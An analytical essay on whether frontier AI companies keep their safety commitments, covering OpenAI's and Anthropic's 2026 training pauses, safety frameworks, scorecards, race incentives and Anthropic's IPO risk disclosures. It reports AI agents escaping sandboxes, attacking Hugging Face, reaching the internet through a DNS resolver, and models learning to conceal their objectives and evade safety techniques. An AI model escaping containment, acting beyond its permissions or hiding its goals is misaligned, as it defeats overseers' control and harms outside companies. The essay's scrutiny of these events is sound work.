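Critics also point to a change in OpenAI's mission statement. In its tax return for 2023, the nonprofit said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", without being constrained by a need to make money for investors. In its return for 2024, it dropped the word "safely" and the reference to investors, and said it aimed to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The change suited a company about to restructure, but OpenAI had used nearly the same words as the new statement in its 2018 charter, so the change is weak evidence that its aims had shifted.

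OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice. When the company revised the framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly announced the change and judged that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk.

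### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing them. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI paused training for two weeks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that developers might have to pace AI development while society adapted. In June, the month before the incident, OpenAI had said that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

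On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an upcoming model, Astra, might also have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on hold and began rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Rewriting safety rules just as a model reaches their highest threshold invites suspicion, though OpenAI was adding restrictions at the same time.

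The new restrictions failed within five weeks. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. Kahn adds that outside researchers at Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend.

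ChatGPT stayed online throughout the pause, so OpenAI lost time against competitors but probably not much immediate revenue. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also had selfish reasons to be careful, since another attack on someone else's computers would have made its legal position worse. California later sued it over at least 80 escapes.

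During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a colleague from another team must write a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. On paper this is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework*, under which leaders can overrule the safety group, but all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI.

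When training resumed, OpenAI described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* how it had used its own models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI probably would not have published these findings if it cared only about its image.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, covers models from research to release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use the model outside research, and another before the public can. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its safety standards. In November, OpenAI rated both of its GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity. The *Preparedness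 Framework* permits such models if OpenAI judges their safeguards good enough.

### Anthropic

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger, loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for handling germs, and required stronger security and safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic also made an unusually clear promise to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could prepare those safeguards.

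In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. But it met its level-3 security standard on time partly because it had narrowed the standard about a week earlier, dropping the requirement to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) still described the policy as a model for the industry. Six months later, having raised $30 billion from investors earlier that month, it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while competitors continued. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it significantly less constrained by its own rules, according to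 Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports Anthropic's defense that the change was a practical response to changed politics and competition, not a surrender to the market. Anthropic added that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Yet in the same week Anthropic kept another promise. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business well beyond the contract it was losing.

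The ban on autonomous weapons was narrower than many people might have assumed. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) describes reports that Anthropic's technology may have helped select targets in a strike on an Iranian girls' school. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that such a use wouldn't cross the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision.

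By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI was advancing drastically faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He says he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous models would behave.

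His plan has three steps. The first is to give outside evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and it is the only step Anthropic committed to unilaterally. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and the third is an international agreement.

Amodei went further on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to NPR, he said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its AI was safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. Taken literally, this pledge restores much of what the company had removed in February, though it depends on how confident the company feels, whereas the 2023 policy set out conditions under which Anthropic had to stop. Anthropic could therefore release a model too early and still keep the pledge, if it had persuaded itself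 that the model was safe.

Eleven days later Amodei reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had caused the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up half of it. The company will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

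Outsiders can't easily check the six weeks, because Anthropic hadn't published the original schedule. Anthropic also kept earning money from its existing models in the meantime. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the company has given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. The evidence from 2026 alone seems to support Mowshowitz's view.

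### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all five frontier developers, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set the level of risk at which the company would refuse to develop or release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features that the published policies share.

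Google DeepMind had its framework ready in time, and in September 2025 extended it to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist being shut down. But it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, but that label did not protect the public, who could already use the model. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

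In 2018, after staff revolted over a Pentagon contract, Google also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and a colleague pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

Meta published its framework just before the February deadline, promising to stop developing a model if the risk was critical and Meta couldn't reduce it. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI escaping human control, so a model could be uncontrollable without triggering it. Mark Zuckerberg had argued for years that releasing models openly was safer. In July 2025, when Meta was paying enormous sums for researchers, he wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released because of the risks. By then Meta had both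 safety and commercial reasons to be careful, so his change of mind is weak evidence of which motivated him.

xAI has the weakest record. The framework it published in February 2025 was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would have a final version within three months, missed that date, and published it in August. By then it had already released Grok 4, which went without a safety report for about six weeks. One of the tests in the final framework requires models to lie less than half the time on a standard measure of honesty. xAI could keep that promise with a model that lied in 43 percent of cases, which is roughly what it reported for Grok 4.

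The slower companies weren't the only ones with late reports. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

### What the scorecards measure

Companies describe their own records more favorably. OpenAI (2025) told the Paris summit that it "remains committed" to its voluntary promises, and Anthropic's account covers outside testing, rewards for finding security flaws and channels for staff complaints. Both are useful lists of what the companies do, but neither company set out to look for failures.

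In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed rubric, based on eight promises that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards, to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. A zero doesn't prove neglect, because a company might be guarding its weights well but disclosing little about it.

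A compliance score depends heavily on which promises the scorers include. OpenAI earned the top score on the White House promises little more than a year after it broke up its superalignment team. Its promise to give that team computing power wasn't one of them, so it didn't count toward the score.

Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the safety frameworks published by 12 of the 20 companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments. They used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. The scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies kept to them, so a company could follow a thin framework to the letter and still score 20 percent.

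The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first overall and in five of the six areas, according to Krishan, though the panel criticized its "questionable military engagements". AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on existential threats. That same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered a third-party review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

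The grades have been low for some time. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got better than a D for existential safety.

The institute isn't neutral. It organized the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, and in 2025 it campaigned to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. It is therefore unlikely to be impressed by anyone's plan for building superintelligence now. The experts give the grades, but the institute chooses the experts and the areas they grade. This gives readers more reason to doubt how low the grades are than to doubt the ranking, since a harsh panel marks every company down. The ranking also fits the rest of the record fairly well, with xAI and Meta behind the other three.

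### Why it is hard to slow down alone

When Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules, both mentioned competitors. In a 2026 working paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn explain why competitors matter so much. They assume that companies see enormous value in reaching AGI first, that careless development could end in catastrophe for everyone, and that resources a company puts into speed can't go to safety. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, their main result is that as more companies join the race, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely.

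A simpler example with made-up rules shows how this works. Suppose two companies, A and B, have equal resources. Each one's chance of reaching AGI first is its share of their combined spending on speed. If the winner spent a third of its resources on speed, the chance of catastrophe is a third. Each company wants the best chance of winning safely.

If A spends a fraction *a* on speed and B spends *b*, A's chance of a safe win is

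*a*(1 − *a*) / (*a* + *b*).

Spending more on speed makes A more likely to win, but it also makes a win by A more likely to end in catastrophe. The two companies each settle on putting one-third of their spending into speed, at which point neither can do better by changing its own share. That share rises to 40 percent with three equal companies and 44 percent with five.

Now suppose A promises to spend only a quarter of its resources on speed.

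| | A wins safely | B wins safely | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No promise, and both spend a third on speed | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A keeps its promise, and B believes it and cuts its own spending on speed to 31% | 33.5% | 38.2% | 28.3% |
| A keeps its promise, but B still spends a third | 32.1% | 38.1% | 29.8% |
| B cuts to 31%, but A secretly goes back to about a third | 34.6% | 33.6% | 31.8% |

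If B believes the promise, it can risk slowing down too, and both companies end up better off, as the economists also find in their own model. But A loses out if B ignores the promise, and A does best if it makes the promise and then breaks it. B knows this and can't see how A divides its resources, so it has little reason to believe A. Altman described the real situation similarly in November, when he spoke of a "race dynamic in the fog of war", according to NPR.

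This helps explain why Amodei started with outside evaluators, whom he calls the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. It also fits Anthropic's June 2026 statement, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree.

The model gives less support to Kaplan's claim that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. In the example, A's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe even when B ignores it, and lowers it further when B responds. Anthropic could answer that its rivals are less careful, so holding back would let whoever cares least about safety win. The example doesn't cover this possibility because it treats the two companies as equally careful. But the answer depends on Anthropic judging itself more careful than its rivals, which people who work there are badly placed to do impartially.

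Kaplan's claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's founding strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He believes that rivals copy good practices, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. There is some evidence that rivals do copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within nine months of Anthropic's, and Wallstreetcn reported in September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay, that OpenAI would let outside organizations assess models during training. If rivals copy Anthropic's responsible practices, some might also follow it in slowing down.

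The economists' other findings make the developers' behavior look less hypocritical. A company may keep racing even when it expects AGI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it took part. It may also sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets it spend more on safety without falling behind. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, limits on computing power don't always help. When there are only a few companies, more resources can make the race safer, because the companies can then invest in safety as well as speed.

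### New evidence or a higher price?

Companies often defend a broken promise by saying that plans should change as evidence arrives. That is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, and a rule written in 2023, before anyone had seen AI agents attack a company, was bound to need revision.

Some of the changes fit this defense well. OpenAI tightened its containment after its agents escaped, and again after the first repairs failed. Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover new dangers as models became more capable. After finding escapes in its own test records, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报.

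The defense fits the looser rules much less well. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it mainly said that its rivals weren't stopping. If evidence about danger had led to the change, one would expect the company to say that its models had turned out safer than it feared. OpenAI's 2025 exception applies when a rival releases something dangerous, which makes the world less safe. Google cited competition when it dropped its ban on weapons work. Meanwhile, the evidence mostly pointed to more danger, as models reached thresholds that the companies had set years earlier as warnings. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests supports the defense best, but a cautious company would assume that a model might be dangerous if tests can't show whether it is.

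So the companies tended to tighten their rules after accidents and loosen them when keeping them would have meant falling behind. When they loosened the rules, what had changed was mostly how much they stood to lose by keeping them. This means an unconditional promise to put safety first is best read as having an unwritten exception for competition, unless something outside the company would enforce it. The pattern doesn't show that the companies' leaders were fooling themselves about the danger, and Kaplan was quite open about the reason for the loosening.

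This list of promises isn't a random sample, because journalists report broken promises but rarely report routine safety tests done on schedule. A fairer study would collect every commitment a company made in a given year, such as 2023. People who didn't know which commitments were kept would estimate how burdensome each would be to keep. The study would then compare how often the company kept the more burdensome commitments and the less burdensome ones.

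AI developers have now kept a few expensive promises, which is evidence against the view that they never put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest example. The delays of 2026 are harder to judge because they were short. OpenAI's two pauses add up to less than a month, and Anthropic has so far announced a delay of six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) says that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

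## Do AI companies tell investors what they tell the public?

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called the S-1. The prospectus includes a section on risk factors, which lists what could go wrong for investors. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, less than seven weeks after its researcher Evan Hubinger said the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade was above 10 percent. Anyone can therefore compare what the company and its staff told the public that autumn with what the company told prospective investors.

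### Why the comparison is useful

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement or left out an important fact, without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, and its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they show they checked the document with reasonable care. An investor who sues over an essay or an interview usually has to prove that the speaker lied or was reckless.

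A signed filing exposes a company to lawsuits mainly for hiding dangers, rather than for exaggerating them. Shareholders sue when a company hid a danger and the share price then fell, but hardly anyone sues because a company warned of a disaster that never came. Lawyers therefore list every danger they can think of. In September an article on The State of AI argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, and that a signed filing would change that. This is only partly right, because a prospectus is a good check on whether a company hides dangers but a poor one on whether it exaggerates them.

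The law also does little about executives who have persuaded themselves that their claims are true. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead investors if the company left out facts that undercut it. An executive whose motivated reasoning has led them to believe that the safety measures will work can therefore say so in a prospectus without lying.

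A case against Alphabet suggests that the informative warnings to investors are those that admit something has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet kept referring investors to its general warnings that such problems could occur, without disclosing this one. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it writes that something "may" happen when it already has.

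### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 69,800 of the 240,000 words in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Many of those words are about competition, regulation and other ordinary business risks, so the count is weak evidence of how frank the company was about AI.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) includes in full the filing's most quoted sentence, in which Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and run it without appropriate safeguards. The wording softens the warning. Anthropic reports that some people are concerned without saying whether the company agrees with them, and it suggests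 that appropriate safeguards would prevent the catastrophe, which is the point in dispute. Hubinger had said in September that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but the sentence gives no indication of this.

Other passages are more informative because Anthropic admits to past or present problems. It told investors that its safeguards are "incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". It also said its most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone trying to develop chemical or biological weapons.

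Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes further admissions. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also do a growing share of the company's research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

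On November 2 Anthropic amended the filing, adding a warning that it "may imminently" reach a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic had publicly answered Jacob Coxon's warning in September. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

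| Subject | In public | To investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction | Hubinger, September: more than 10 percent likely within a decade | Some people inside and outside the company have raised concerns |
| Safeguards | Spokesperson, September: among the strongest in the industry | Incomplete, and people have already got around them |
| Knowing whether a model is safe | Amodei, November: the company will take as long as it needs to be confident | Its ability to measure alignment may decline |
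| AI that speeds up AI research | Amodei, September: AI is advancing drastically faster because it helps build its successors | The company may imminently reach its own threshold for this |
| Slowing down | Amodei, September: outside evaluators now, everything else by agreement with others | The same, according to Mowshowitz |

The last two rows match closely. Anthropic had made a similar point as early as June, days after it confidentially filed its first papers for the offering. It suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if the company's peers agreed and somebody could enforce it, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

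The prospectus describes the risk of extinction much more mildly than staff had in public. Hubinger was speaking for himself, but Amodei has also given figures between 10 and 25 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives soften their phrasing in the press "to sound sensible" and are more frightened in private. If he is right, the prospectus is milder than public statements that executives had already toned down.

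The filing gave investors a less reassuring account of the safeguards than the spokesperson gave the public. The two statements don't contradict each other, since the strongest safeguards in an industry can still be incomplete.

The third row worries me most because its two statements undermine each other. Three weeks before Amodei made his promise, Anthropic warned that the measurements such confidence should rest on may get worse. Confidence could still grow as they get worse, because a model that hides its objectives well would look safer in tests than one that hides them badly.

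### Candor, boilerplate or understatement

Nolan called the list "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company about to go public. Anthropic also had reasons to say less. Chakravorti notes that it warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company also warned that its stance on safety could bring hostile scrutiny and regulation.

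A more cynical reader would call the extinction sentence legal protection. On September 10, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers might handle "a doozy of a risk factor" and included its own attempt at drafting one. By then Coxon and Hubinger had spoken publicly, so the lawyers could hardly have defended leaving extinction out.

The sentence probably did Anthropic little harm with investors, too. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone. If it did, shares in a soap company would be as worthless as shares in Anthropic, so the risk gives her no reason to prefer the soap company, unless she expects frightened governments to restrict AI first. Admitting that people have got around the safeguards is more harmful, since it can put off customers and help someone suing the company. That admission is therefore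 better evidence about the safeguards than the extinction sentence is about what the company's leaders believe.

The warnings didn't deter buyers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company sold the shares for $83.

Mowshowitz takes a third view, that Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot". He found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, so it also understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced on November 30 gives some support to the claim that it understated this sacrifice.

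Mowshowitz seems right about extinction, which the filing discusses more vaguely than Anthropic's own staff do. His reading fits the passages on safeguards less well, because a company trying only to sound normal would be unlikely to volunteer that its models are learning to conceal their objectives. Fear of lawsuits could explain both the vagueness about extinction and the detail about safeguards, since shareholders can sue over a failed safeguard but could not sue after extinction.

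### Risks to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects instead that the filing covers harms "as they might become a cost to Anthropic" and leaves out how AI might harm people who own no shares. He and Oxfam keep a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases and other reports. Its examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through overreliance on an algorithm. Chakravorti found that the prospectus mentions overreliance once and never mentions the loss of skills.

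These examples show why a long list of risk factors is a poor substitute for a safety report. A prospectus exists to inform investors, so a severe harm may not belong in it if the company will never have to pay for that harm. The examples don't show that Anthropic hid anything, and the Dutch case had nothing to do with its products.

Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would cover harm to outsiders, who checks the AI, and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware law already gives Anthropic a legal basis for something like this. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people its conduct affects, and must report periodically on how it has done so. Chakravorti says Anthropic's reports so far describe effort rather than results.

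### What the other companies file

Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have warned investors about AI for years, in much milder language. Microsoft wrote in 2018 that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and that biased data could hurt its reputation. Alphabet warned in its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise ethical and legal problems that damage its brands. In its report for 2024, Meta listed misinformation, bias and privacy among the risks of generative AI.

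None of these passages mentions extinction, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, both signed the 2023 statement warning of it. The contrast is clearest at Meta, whose report for 2024 listed generative AI risks for investors but didn't name chemical or biological attacks. Within days of filing that report, Meta published its safety framework, which covers both.

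So in this small sample the larger companies, like Anthropic, sounded calmer about catastrophe to investors than they or their executives did in public. We would expect this if they exaggerate the danger to the public, but it could also be because a company has to tell investors what matters to its own finances. Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have large businesses besides AI, so an AI safety failure short of catastrophe would hurt them less than it would hurt Anthropic, which has little else to sell.

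The dates also differ. Anthropic wrote its prospectus after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems, and the other passages are at least a year and a half older. The annual reports that Alphabet and Meta file in early 2027 will allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI's prospectus would be better still, because OpenAI's business is so similar to Anthropic's.

### What happens to companies that exaggerate

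The SEC has punished several companies for "AI washing", which means overstating what their AI does. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges. Delphia had told clients that its AI models used their data to pick investments, but it had no such models. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders.

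In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. He told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to prosecutors, AI completed effectively none of them, and contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand.

All these cases were about what a product could do at the time, which an investigator can check. It is much harder to prosecute a company for forecasting that AGI will arrive in two years or that safety measures will control it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on, and they might well treat "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" that way.

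The closest precedent for a false safety claim comes from aviation. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing told the public in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, the company had already decided internally that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety problem and needed changing. A second 737 MAX crashed the following March. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

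An AI company could face a similar case if it called a model safe when its own records showed that it had found otherwise.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of its critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized it, as it had the 2023 statement on extinction. The signatories say Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to amass power. The introduction says Anthropic's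 rivals are racing too, but only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company.

*Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Roman Yampolskiy. Other signers were Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, Gary Marcus, who had written that AI is not going to kill all humans, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

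*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger in a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good. Their agreement is less impressive than it looks, and is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is, because they mainly accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone can sign because Anthropic is building it anyway, while someone who thinks the danger is overblown can object to Anthropic using that danger as advertising.

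Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September. Its spokesperson said the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and was the first developer to publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

The record supports the charge about recursive self-improvement fairly well. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Rijo reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. But the six-week delay, which came after the statement, is some evidence that Anthropic isn't racing at full speed.

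Anthropic uses safety to attract investors. On the cover of its prospectus, it describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, and its video for investors has a chapter on "Frontier and safety research". That would be deceptive only if the commitment were hollow, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks it largely is. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company's policies always neglected the everyday harm its models could do, and calls its reputation a "veneer of safety".

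The charge that pledges were quietly dropped is partly right. Anthropic did drop its promise to pause, but Jared Kaplan explained the decision openly, so "quietly" is unfair. It better describes how the company narrowed a security standard about a week before having to meet it.

The lobbying charge rests largely on a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices and that leaked in October. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and says it might make dangerous releases harder to stop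 than they are now.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had openly promoted for months into legal language, and left out some ideas the company would like to see become law. Mowshowitz (2026) wasn't satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would settle for.

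The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in February that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. If the developer can't tell, a government agency would struggle to prove that disaster was imminent, and the model would go on sale. The draft would therefore have served Anthropic's commercial interests, whether or not that was why the company wrote it.

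Whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company" depends on the standard. The AI Safety Index ranked it first among nine developers in 2026, so it may well be safer than its rivals. But it has told investors that its safeguards are incomplete and that it may become worse at measuring alignment, which gives them reason not to assume that its models are safe.

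## Are warnings about AI danger a sales pitch?

Some signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement think Anthropic advertises its models by exaggerating how dangerous they are. Critics have made this charge against the whole industry since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, but they disagree about what the companies gain. Warnings might impress customers and investors, bring in laws that hold back competitors, or keep the public from noticing harm that AI already does. A company could attempt any one of these without the others, so each accusation needs to be tested separately.

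### Danger as advertising

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but warns that the results will be bad. For example, someone who warns that Facebook's algorithms can control people's minds is claiming something that Facebook's advertising salespeople would love to be true.

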